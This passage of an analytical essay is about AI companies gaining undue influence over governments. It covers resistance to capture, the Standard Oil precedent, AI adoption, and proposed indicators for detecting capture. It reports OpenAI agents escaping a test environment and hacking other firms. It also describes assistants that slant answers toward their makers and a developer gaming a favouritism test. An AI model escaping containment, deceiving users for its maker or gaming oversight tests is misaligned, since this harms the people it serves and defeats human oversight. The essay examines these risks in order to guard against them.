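People who lose influence may organise to get it back. *Why do we need social singularity?*, by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises the best-known gradual scenarios for leaving this out. Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe many feedback loops, but Jedlička points out that all of them make the danger worse. The scenarios include no loops that would reduce it, such as job losses leading voters to elect a government that taxes automation. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, given how often people have fought over new technology.

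In the simple feedback model above, correction by courts, voters and competitors had a fixed strength, c. Jedlička's criticism implies that c would rise as people lost more, and the stronger correction might stop a group that would otherwise take over.

### How resistance forms

People act on their interpretation of events, even if it is wrong. If a bank's customers believe it is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Likewise, the public response to layoffs will depend on whether people blame AI, whatever the real cause.

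Interpretation matters politically once people organise around it, a step Jedlička calls mobilisation. In 2023 Hollywood writers struck for almost five months, partly over AI, and won a contract that bars studios from making them use it. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. But mobilisation provokes countermobilisation. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", such as the employees and suppliers of AI companies, defending the industry against "anti-AI radicals" who have lost jobs or autonomy.

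He also expects reactance, the urge to restore a threatened freedom. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, users campaigned to bring it back under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that posts about losing a choice were more likely than other posts to contain demands about users' rights. That fits reactance, but these users were angry at losing a product they relied on, so the campaign shows dependence as much as resistance.

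Jedlička does not say when these mechanisms would be strong enough to stop capture. He accepts that gradual capture could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a failed revolt can strengthen whoever is in power. The English machine-breakers had little lasting effect.

The best reply to Jedlička is that epistemic capture would make people less able to mobilise. 80,000 Hours expects voters, the media and others who hold power today to fight hard to keep it, but only if they can tell what is happening. To resist a captured regulator, people must notice that its decisions favour one company, agree that this is no coincidence and find others willing to act. Each step is harder if their AI assistants never mention the pattern and fewer journalists are looking for it.

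A company can also take away people's means to object without deceiving them, by turning a disputed choice into a technical detail. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of ad blockers. Browser extensions could once intercept and cancel any request a web page made, and communities of users maintained the lists of what to block. Google later changed Chrome so that the browser itself applies a limited number of blocking rules, and extensions keep their full powers only in other browsers. Many people could still block adverts, so they had little reason to protest, but the communities had lost much of their say in what was blocked.

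This reply is weaker for losses that people feel directly. Someone who has lost a job does not need an assistant to tell them, though they may need help finding out who is responsible.

### The campaign against Standard Oil

Americans have reversed a concentration of economic power before, but it took decades. In 1882 John D. Rockefeller and his partners put about 40 companies, which together refined about 90 per cent of the country's oil, under a single board of trustees. Other industries copied the arrangement, and people began to call such combinations "trusts".

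Standard Oil's methods came to light because they hurt people who understood the business. Railways gave the company secret discounts, so rival refiners paid more to ship the same oil. A New York legislative committee exposed the discounts in 1879, and court cases later put more documents on the public record. The journalist Ida Tarbell, whose father had been an independent oil producer, used those documents in a history of the company that *McClure's Magazine* published from 1902 to 1904. In 1908 the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst released letters showing that a Standard executive had sent money to politicians, including a senator from Ohio. Two office employees had taken the letters and sold them.

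Independent oil producers and refiners organised against Standard Oil early on. Farmers' associations, which had their own grievances against the railways, campaigned against monopolies in general. By 1888 both main parties opposed trusts in their platforms, and in 1890 Congress passed the Sherman Act with a single vote against it.

The act then did little to trusts for more than a decade. In 1895 the Supreme Court held that the act did not cover a near-monopoly in sugar refining, because manufacturing was not commerce. After Ohio's highest court ordered Standard's Ohio company to leave the trust, Standard reorganised under New Jersey's friendlier laws. The federal government did not sue to break up the company until 1906, and it won in the Supreme Court in 1911, 29 years after the trust began. By then new oil fields and competitors had cut Standard's share of refining to about two-thirds.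 Rockefeller kept his shares in the successor companies and became richer.

AI would change several of the conditions that made this possible. Standard's rivals could compare freight rates, but there is no price to compare when a company gains influence through slanted advice. AI agents handling a company's correspondence would not sell its letters to a newspaper, although they would leave records that a court could demand. Tarbell's readers could find her work without using a Standard Oil product, but many people now reach journalism through AI companies' search engines and assistants. The most important difference may be how quickly dependence develops. The Pentagon came to rely on a single AI model within about two years of first using it, so a remedy that took three decades would come far too late.

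AI could make capture easier to resist in some ways. Investigators can use it to search in days through documents that would have taken the journalist Ida Tarbell years. If a court broke up an AI company, it could give each successor a complete copy of the company's model, which it couldn't do with an oil refinery. It would still have to divide the chips and staff.

### How fast AI is spreading

Slow adoption would leave more time for a campaign like that. In a guide published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities advance quickly. A presentation by Narayanan, *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the process into four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies build products with it, early users learn what the products are good for, and organisations and laws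 adapt. Different things slow each stage, and better models do not remove most of them. For example, a hospital with an accurate diagnostic system would still be subject to malpractice law and medical-device rules.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day.

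Whether AI is spreading unusually fast depends partly on when one starts counting. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026), both affiliated with the AI company micro1, start from the release of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. They find that seven years later, by the second quarter of 2026, 45 per cent of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs. The internet took about as long to reach that level, and the personal computer took 16 years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) starts from ChatGPT's launch in 2022 and measures use among all working-age adults. On that basis, AI has spread faster than both the internet and the personal computer.

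Much of this use is shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses Census Bureau data, found that 18 per cent of American firms used AI around the start of 2026, and that 57 per cent of those used it in three or fewer business functions. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts adoption among individuals at 62 per cent in May 2026, but only a quarter of users reported using it every day. However, use is deepening quickly. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which analysed OpenAI's records, found that the amount of text generated by the company's business product rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among firms that already had the product.

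Employment figures also fit a slow spread of AI. In Esposito and Zhang's economic model, a sudden large improvement in AI immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 per cent, but no such fall has occurred. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours dip by only about a quarter of 1 per cent, which is too little to detect in payroll statistics.

Critics reply that past technologies are a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and reports the argument that highly capable AI, unlike electric motors, could speed up its own adoption. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

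Slow adoption of AI across the economy would mainly delay the loss of wages and income tax that the intelligence curse depends on. It protects less against other routes to capture, because powerful organisations are the furthest along in adopting AI. In the Census data, between 50 and 60 per cent of very large firms in information, finance and professional services already used it. A company can gain a hold over a ministry even if that ministry is its only government customer, and it can lobby without having any government customers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note that attackers can use AI to cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it.

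They have also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. Claude's success against the charity canvassers is only weak evidence against that prediction, because a small gift to charity is hardly contrary to the donor's interests.

### What the public thinks

Americans have become more hostile to AI while using it more. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reports that 51 per cent used AI to research topics in March 2026, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. Over the same period, the share who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent.

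Many people already suspect AI companies' motives. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), large majorities said these companies were encouraging AI use to give themselves more power, and two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use. If the companies were already shaping public opinion in their favour, they would probably be more popular.

Concern about AI also crosses party lines. In a Fox News poll (2026), 80 per cent of voters, including 77 per cent of Republicans, wanted regulation to put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. But voters may struggle to act on this concern because few people think either party has an advantage in handling AI, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Their wishes also conflict. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people generally wanted AI development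 to slow down, yet most also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China.

Data centres give opponents a physical target. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building new ones, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A town can refuse planning permission without understanding AI models. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that by July, support for a moratorium was becoming mainstream among House Democrats. A moratorium would limit the companies' growth, but it could also protect those that already have data centres from new competitors.

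### Protest inside the AI companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). A week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

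The open letter from frontier lab employees asked for the ability to slow down later rather than an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement that Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the obstacle in its title. The companies might all prefer a slower pace, but each would lose ground by slowing down alone. A binding agreement would solve that problem, but it could also let the current leaders limit competition, so it would need outside supervision.

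Protests that oppose a company's plans are a better test of employees' power, and the results so far are mixed. Staff objections led OpenAI's president to drop his planned donation to Leading the Future. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees also urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, but the Pentagon still found replacements for Claude. Employees will have less leverage if AI takes over more of their research.

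### Measures that could prevent capture

80,000 Hours lists several ways to keep power over AI distributed, but most are untested proposals, and it is unclear how much of the problem they would solve even together. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that even transparency rules and audits, which people on both sides of the debate support, have not yet led to concrete federal action.

Sharing the best models with legislators, auditors and other trusted outsiders would reduce the advantage a developer gains by keeping them to itself. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let American and British government institutes test models before release. Germany decided in June 2026 to set up its own institute, according to LawAI (2026). Such institutes give governments staff who can judge a model without relying on its maker. But a company that let them test only the models it planned to sell could still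 hide a better one. LawAI argues that governments need to see more of what companies deploy internally.

Outside audits give officials an alternative to relying on a company's own tests. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that the accuracy of an audit depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. Industrial plants there hired the firms that audited their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less. The same design could work for AI, though bias in a model is much harder to measure than pollution.

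Public compute makes academics less dependent on companies' hardware. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened in 2025, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. That is enough to test models and train small ones, but xAI had about 200,000 chips at a single site that year. Britain bought its chips from Nvidia, so the project did not reduce concentration in chipmaking.

Independent funding would weaken companies' influence over which questions researchers study. In 2005 Italy's medicines agency began paying for independent drug research with a 5 per cent levy on pharmaceutical companies' promotional spending. A similar levy on AI companies could fund studies of how much ministries depend on them, though researchers might still need the companies' data.

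Using several suppliers makes it cheaper for an agency to leave any one of them. The Pentagon cancelled a $10 billion cloud contract with Microsoft in 2021 and divided the replacement among four companies, yet it later came to depend on one AI model. An agency gets the benefit only if it regularly does real work on more than one system. Doing so costs money every year and guards against a dispute that may never happen, so it is an obvious cut when budgets are tight.

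AI tools for public reasoning could help people understand each other and organise without relying on a company's account of events. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator that drafts statements a divided group can accept. In tests with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators, and groups became less divided (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024). But a mediator's owner can influence what counts as common ground. An open-source tool is easier to check. Taiwan used one called Polis to consult the public on rules for Uber. Polis groups people by how they vote on each other's statements.

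### Could these measures make the state too powerful?

80,000 Hours points out that closer government oversight, as a measure against capture by companies, could make capture by officials easier. Publicising the danger might also prompt ambitious people to attempt capture, or lead rival groups to race for control.

Kapoor and Narayanan are most wary of measures that restrict companies before any harm has occurred, burden people who did not cause the harm, and bypass the normal legislative process. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan are writing about misuse of AI, such as cyberattacks, but their concern applies to capture too. A government that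 licensed AI models could refuse a licence to a company whose assistant criticised the government. Companies that wanted to keep competitors out would also have more to gain from influencing the licensing office.

This danger varies greatly between measures. Research grants and public computers give officials little control over what AI models tell people, while a government kill switch would give them a great deal. The danger from audits depends largely on how a government divides the work. If one body assigns the auditors, another publishes their findings and a court decides the penalties, neither a company nor a minister can get the result they want by winning over a single office.

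## Which indicators would show that capture is under way?

Voters, courts and auditors can use these defences only if they notice capture, which can look like good judgement from outside. Suppose a health ministry has renewed its contract with one AI company three times, follows the company's forecasts and opposes a bill that the company also opposes. The company may have undue influence over the ministry, or the ministry may have chosen the best system on sale, relied on accurate forecasts and opposed a badly written bill.

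If people miss a real case of capture, the company has more time to make itself irreplaceable. But a false alarm might lead a ministry to give up a useful system, or deprive voters of a regulator that was protecting them. Carpenter and Moss complain that people who allege capture too often want to abolish the agency, when reforming it might be enough.

### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss think anyone who claims that an industry has captured a regulator should do the following:

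- state what the public interest is, in a form that others could show to be mistaken
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry intended the move and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

For the hypothetical agency that uses an AI system to assess disability claims, the law provides a definition of the public interest by setting out who is entitled to a payment. If wrongful rejections rise from 5 to 12 per cent after the agency signs a new contract that pays the supplier a share of any savings, policy has moved towards the supplier's interest. Investigators would still need emails, contract drafts or testimony to show that the supplier pushed for stricter assessments and knew what their effect would be. If rejections rose just as much at agencies with other suppliers, a budget cut would be a better explanation.

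Even a document that seems to show capture may prove little. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the act that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railways. He wrote that the commission could be made "of great use to the railroads" because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one man with a stake in the matter expected the commission to do. An email in which an AI executive boasted about a friendly regulator would have the same weakness.

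The economist George Stigler proposed finding out who gains from a rule and inferring that lawmakers intended the gain. Another economist, Roger Noll, warned that this method will nearly always seem to find capture, because every regulation moves income from some people to others. A rule's survival does not prove capture either. When large firms stopped asking for changes to American limits on cotton dust, W. Kip Viscusi concluded that they liked how the cost of compliance kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing any American law could explain the rule's survival equally well. Likewise, a large AI developer's support for a safety law it already obeys does not by itself prove capture.

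Several generations of researchers have found that agencies' decisions correlate with what industry wants, according to *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014). But few could rule out explanations other than capture, such as industry and the public wanting the same thing.

Proof of capture, including intent, is the right standard for deciding whether to punish a company or abolish an agency, but it is too demanding for deciding when to take precautions. The evidence of intent may be in the company's own files, and an AI system can favour its maker without anyone having planned it. A ministry, for example, does not need such proof before it tests whether it could change suppliers.

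### Asking firms who shapes the rules

Because state capture is secretive, Hellman and colleagues asked the firms affected by it. *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* reports that interviewers for their 1999 survey met owners or managers of 125 to 150 firms in most countries and 550 in Russia. The researchers selected firms at random within quotas for size and ownership.

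The interviewers asked managers whether private payments to public officials had directly and significantly affected their firm. They asked about payments that might influence decisions in parliament, the executive, the criminal courts, the civil courts, the central bank and the political parties. Managers could answer without admitting to anything. The survey also identified "captor firms", which had bought influence over the rules themselves.

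A country's overall score was the average share of firms that reported each form of capture (Kaufmann 2024, *State Capture Matters*). If 40 per cent of firms reported the sale of parliamentary votes, 20 per cent the sale of court decisions and 30 per cent payments to political parties, the score on those three items would be 30 per cent.

A random survey of 150 firms can separate badly captured countries from the rest, but it would miss gradual change. If the true share of affected firms is 30 per cent, the survey's estimate could easily be off by 7 points in either direction. Two such surveys would have to differ by more than 10 points before anyone could be confident that capture had changed.

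Hellman and Kaufmann report that captor firms grew fast in high-capture countries but had few advantages in low-capture ones. Among countries that had reformed their economies at the same pace, capture was much rarer where civil liberties were stronger. This supports the idea that open criticism restrains capture, though capture might also lead governments to restrict civil liberties.

Most of AI companies' influence is legal, so a survey about it would have to ask about something other than bribes. Kaufmann describes a better model called crony bias, which he and Hellman built from a 2002 survey. Firms rated how much influence various groups had had on recent laws affecting their business. A firm's crony bias is the influence it attributes to people with close personal ties to political leaders, minus the influence it attributes to its own trade association. If a manager gave the president's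 friends 4 out of 5 and the association 1, the firm's crony bias would be 3. Researchers could ask hospitals, newspapers and small software firms every year to rate the influence of AI companies and of their own trade associations in the same way.

Survey answers would reflect reputation as well as influence. Most Americans already suspect AI companies of seeking power, so a hostile news story might raise the score without any change in the law. People also cannot report influence they have not noticed, which makes surveys a poor way to detect epistemic capture.

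### Traces in laws, contracts and share prices

Researchers can look for capture in laws as well as in people's opinions. In a study that Kaufmann reviews, Slinko, Zhuravskaya and Yakovlev searched Russian regional laws from 1992 to 2000 for special treatment of particular firms. The larger the share of this treatment that went to five firms, the more captured they considered the region. Firms with political power performed better, while small businesses in captured regions grew less. Researchers could similarly count the clauses in AI laws that benefit only one or two developers, such as the exemption Mistral sought in the EU's AI Act.

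Fazekas and Tóth searched announcements of Hungarian public contracts from 2009 to 2012 for warning signs such as very short deadlines for bids. They then looked for tightly connected groups of organisations whose contracts had many of these signs. A similar search of AI contracts would need to include additional signs, such as a high fee for leaving early or a ban on publishing the system's error rate.

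Share prices can show what investors think political connections are worth. Fisman found that when rumours spread that Indonesia's President Suharto was ill, firms with close ties to him lost value compared with other firms. This suggested that much of their value came from those ties. Applying this test to an AI company would require news that affected its political allies but nothing else about its business.

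Kaufmann has also built a State Capture Index covering 172 countries from 1996 to 2022. It combines 19 variables on the rule of law, on policy and politics, and on conditions that make capture easier, such as acute inequality. Rich countries do worse on this index, relative to others, than on conventional measures of corruption. That fits the concern about AI companies, because conventional measures mostly count illegal payments. But the series ends in the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The index could also rise just because inequality rose, even if no institution changed its behaviour.

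### Proposals for measuring power over AI

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track how much widely consumed content people created. A third measure, the complexity of legislation, would be a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. They accept that measurement will be difficult, partly because there is often no outside standard for judging how well an institution serves people.

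These measures would show how much work AI does, but not who it does that work for. If AI wrote half of all news articles, readers would be much safer with fifty competing owners than with one. Legislation could also become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI.

Other proposals pay more attention to who holds power. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose combining many observations into a single measure of how much power different groups have to shape AI. They hope to make it simple enough for policymakers to follow over time, but the measure is still a plan and has not been used to score anyone. Mushkani (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, presents an index that evaluates AI producers by how far the people they affect can shape a system's objectives, data, safeguards and use. A producer could do well on this index and still have customers who cannot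 leave. The PowerBench tests cover the narrower question of whether models help users who seek power, and Martorell and colleagues do not claim that the tests measure concentration.

Reversibility is worth measuring separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people, who may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. An agency can test all three by rejecting a recommendation, moving some work to another supplier, or asking to renegotiate the contract.

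### Twelve indicators

The table below combines these ideas with the evidence on each mechanism. Its warning levels are rough judgements about when somebody should start asking questions, because no study has tested them.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Warning level | Innocent explanation | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Economic** | | | | |
| How long one developer has clearly led | No lasting leader; Epoch AI put open models about three months behind in late 2025 | Two years, with the gap still widening | It makes better models | Public test results |
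| Delay between a model's first internal use and its public release | No regular figure | Over a year, or longer with each new model | Safety testing | Developers |
| Price of a fixed level of performance | Falling, as of April 2026 | No fall for a year after several developers have left the market | Shortage of chips or electricity | Public price lists |
| Share of government revenue from the largest AI company | Unknown; all US corporate income tax was about 11% of federal revenue in 2024 | 5% | A brief boom in profits | Tax authorities |
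| **Political** | | | | |
| AI companies' influence on laws, as other firms rate it, minus that of the firms' own associations | No survey yet | Rises in two surveys running | AI companies know more about AI | Anyone could run the survey |
| Share of disputes over AI rules that industry groups win | No count; they won lower fines in New York but failed to stop audits in Illinois | Nearly all for two years | They had the better arguments | Public records; private requests stay with companies and officials |
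| **Epistemic** | | | | |
| Answers that favour the assistant's maker (1 = always, 0 = equal treatment) | *Corporate Loyalty* found that some systems played down their makers' controversies | Above 0.2 in two successive versions of a widely used assistant | The maker behaved better than its rivals | Anyone can test; only the maker can trace the cause |
| Errors that different models share | Same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong; chance would give 33% | 80% on the kind of question the institution decides | Mistakes in the answer key | Public test results |
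| Share of planted errors that staff catch without AI | No regular figure | Falls by a quarter in two years | Harder tests or many new staff | The institution |
| **Reversibility** | | | | |
| Time and cost of changing supplier | The Pentagon moved about 90% of its classified work in just over six months | Over a year, or more than a year's contract price | Unusually complex or secret work | The institution and its suppliers |
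| Work that stops when the AI is switched off | No regular figure | Essential services stop and staff cannot restart them by other means | The service never existed without software | The institution |
| Last time the institution overruled its main supplier on something important | The Pentagon, February 2026 | Three years ago, despite disagreements | The supplier gave good advice | Internal records; sometimes courts |

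Recent events give some basis for the warning levels. The Pentagon took roughly two years to become reliant on a single AI model. A company that supplied 5 per cent of American federal revenue would pay nearly half as much as all companies together now pay in corporate income tax, so officials would be reluctant to antagonise it.

How large a lead appears depends heavily on the test used to measure it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) distinguishes measures of performance that have an upper limit from those on which more investment keeps improving results. On a measure with a limit, the gap between two developers first grows and then shrinks. Suppose two developers improve at the same pace, with one always a year behind. On a test with a maximum score of 100, they might score 2 and 0 at first, then 73 and 27, and finally 100 and 98. The gap in scores grows from 2 points to 46 and returns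 to 2, while the gap in time remains one year.

A measurement taken in the middle would therefore exaggerate the danger, and one taken at the end might hide it. The two developers could score the same on the test while the leader was still far ahead on something with no obvious limit, such as a trading program's profit. The paper argues that heavy investment can protect such a lead permanently. Anyone tracking the length of a lead should use several measures, including some that no model is close to maxing out.

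Prices are the most reassuring indicator so far. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, finds that prices have fallen for a given quality of model while the numbers of developers and models have grown. It also warns of bottlenecks in data, computing power and skills. The OECD tracks the cheapest model at each level of quality, which is better for this purpose than tracking an average price, because the average would rise whenever customers moved to more capable models.

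A ministry could measure how much it depends on its AI system by turning the system off for a day and recording which work stopped. This switch-off test adapts a scale that Sharma and colleagues used to grade people's reliance on Claude. At the lowest level, AI is one tool among many and the user functions normally without it, while at the moderate level the user has difficulty functioning and feels distress when it is unavailable.

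### Early and late signs

Some of these indicators change while an institution can still respond easily. For example, its staff catch fewer planted errors, changing supplier takes a little longer each year, or a developer keeps each new model to itself for longer. Other indicators change only once a company can already use its position. By the time one company pays 5 per cent of a government's revenue, or industry groups win nearly every dispute, the officials who would have to respond may be afraid to. Stead and Hobbs also distinguish acquiring power from entrenching it, and they list the disappearance of alternatives as one way societies could become dependent on AI.

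Early signs will produce many false alarms, because most agencies that rely on one supplier will never be captured. The response to them should therefore be cheap and useful even when the alarm is false, such as moving a tenth of the work to a second system or training a few people to do it by hand. Late signs are better evidence and justify more drastic steps, such as a public inquiry or a forced separation of businesses, but a government that waits for late signs may no longer have the staff to take those steps.

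The signs can appear in a different order. An agency with plenty of skilled staff might stop overruling its supplier because a minister has told it to. A late sign would then appear without the early ones, and testing the staff's skills would not reveal it.

### Applying the indicators to the Pentagon

Most institutions publish little data on these indicators, but the dispute with Anthropic made some of the Pentagon's public. At the start of 2026, the Pentagon relied on one model and had never tested how quickly it could stop using it. Doing so took about seven months by the Pentagon's own timetable, less than the one-year warning level. The Pentagon had also kept some ability to judge the system, since it compared new versions of Claude with people and earlier models before approving them.

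Decisions also did not repeatedly favor the supplier. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions when the Pentagon asked, and the Pentagon expelled it for keeping the remaining two. On this evidence, the Pentagon was dependent but not captured. The record does not show how many errors Pentagon staff would catch without AI or what would happen if every AI system went down at once.

The time it takes to leave an AI supplier can also differ between uses within one institution, so a single figure for the whole institution can hide the difference. The Defense Department could replace Claude for general work, but its National Security Agency was reportedly deploying Anthropic's Mythos during the dispute.

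Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof is harder to apply. Congress has not decided which forms of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to allow, so the statutes do not show whether Anthropic's two prohibitions served or obstructed the public interest. People who disagree about that will also disagree about which side was trying to turn policy away from the public interest.

The case also exposes a flaw in the last indicator. Overruling a supplier normally suggests that an institution is independent, but the California court found that the government had acted mainly because Anthropic criticised it in public, and that its wider bans were unlawful. An overruling should count as a healthy sign only if the institution acted lawfully and for reasons connected with its work. Otherwise, a government that bullied its suppliers would look healthier than one that treated them fairly. The table also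 does little to help detect officials who use a supplier's AI for their own ends. Detecting them would require separate indicators, such as how often suppliers refuse improper requests.

### Why combinations matter

A single warning sign is weak evidence because capture is probably uncommon and innocent explanations are common. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agencies are captured, and a sign appears in 70 per cent of captured agencies and 20 per cent of the others. The sign would appear in 35 captured agencies and 190 uncaptured ones, so an agency that shows it would have only about a 16 per cent chance of being captured.

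If an agency shows three such signs and they are independent, the chance that it is captured rises to 69 per cent. About 17 captured agencies would show all three (50 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), as would about 8 uncaptured ones (950 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

Signs of capture often share a cause, which may be innocent. An excellent product could explain why its maker has led for years, why customers rarely leave and why officials seldom overrule its advice, so all three signs together might be little more evidence of capture than one. It would not explain an assistant that plays down its maker's scandals or a contract that forbids the agency to publish errors. Signs from different groups in the table are therefore stronger evidence than signs from the same group, because one innocent cause is less likely to account for them all.

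The most worrying combination is an agency that cannot leave its supplier, has no staff able to catch the supplier's errors, and keeps making decisions that benefit the supplier at the public's expense. The first two conditions make the agency vulnerable, and the third suggests that someone is exploiting it. Economic warning signs also deserve more weight when epistemic ones appear with them, because in the feedback model above, society's ability to correct a group weakened as the group came to control more information.

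A good result on one indicator can also mean something different in light of the others. Falling prices, for example, are much less encouraging if developers are leaving the market and those that remain are losing money.

### How companies and agencies could game the measures

Once people know an indicator matters, they have a reason to improve the reading without fixing the problem. A developer could release a weaker version of each model early, which would shorten the apparent delay between internal use and public release, while keeping the best version in-house. It could also train its assistant to pass a published test of favouritism. Industry groups could deliberately lose a few minor disputes with a regulator to make it look independent.

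Agencies could cheat too. An official who fears a poor audit result might pay for a second AI system that nobody uses, hold the switch-off test on a quiet Sunday, or overrule the supplier on something trivial, such as the colour of a form. Cheating is harder if auditors measure the work done on each system instead of counting contracts, ask new questions each time, and choose the test day themselves. Assigning pollution auditors at random and paying them centrally made their reports more truthful in Gujarat, and could do the same here.

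An article in ProMarket says that one obstacle to preventing capture is the lack of qualified auditors who can measure it without bias. It suggests that a clear and widely accepted index of capture might still prompt officials to think harder about whether the companies they regulate have undue influence. The index would not need to be very precise to have this effect, but officials would have to trust that its creators were not simply hostile to the industry.

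Combining the indicators into a single score would make them easier to game. Suppose an agency gets a danger score out of 10 for each of the four groups of indicators in the table: 6, 5, 5 and 4, an average of 5. Its supplier then cuts prices in exchange for a longer contract. The economic score falls to 2 and the reversibility score rises to 7, so the average drops to 4.75 even though the agency would now find it harder to leave the supplier. Publishing the four scores separately would make this trade visible.

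### Data that nobody has or publishes

Five of the twelve indicators are not measured regularly, and the share of revenue that comes from the largest AI company is unknown. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable AI systems are also the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold their training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts.

Some of the missing figures already exist but are not public. Developers know when their staff began using each model, and could report the date to a government testing institute without revealing how the model works. Tax authorities usually have to keep each company's payments confidential, but they could publish the combined share of tax paid by the ten largest AI companies. Companies could be required to state in their lobbying disclosures which clauses they supported or opposed.

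Other figures do not exist because nobody has collected them. Probably few agencies have tested what their staff can still do without AI, and an agency learns the true cost of changing suppliers only by moving some of its work. A typical contract does not require anyone to record when and why officials rejected an AI system's advice. A log would show whether rejections were becoming rarer, but this might be because the advice had improved rather than because officials were deferring more. Checking a random sample of accepted recommendations would help distinguish the two.

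The hardest indicator to measure is what assistants tell users about the companies that made them. Outsiders can send test questions, but a company could recognise the tests, and real conversations contain follow-up questions and personal details that tests leave out. Volunteers could donate their conversations, as WildChat's users did, but people who agree to that may not be typical users.

Measuring change also requires a starting point. The first survey of state capture took place eight years after the Soviet Union ended, so it could compare countries but not show how capture had developed in any of them. An agency will be able to tell in 2030 whether its staff have lost the ability to check an AI system only if it tests them before they have relied on the system for years.
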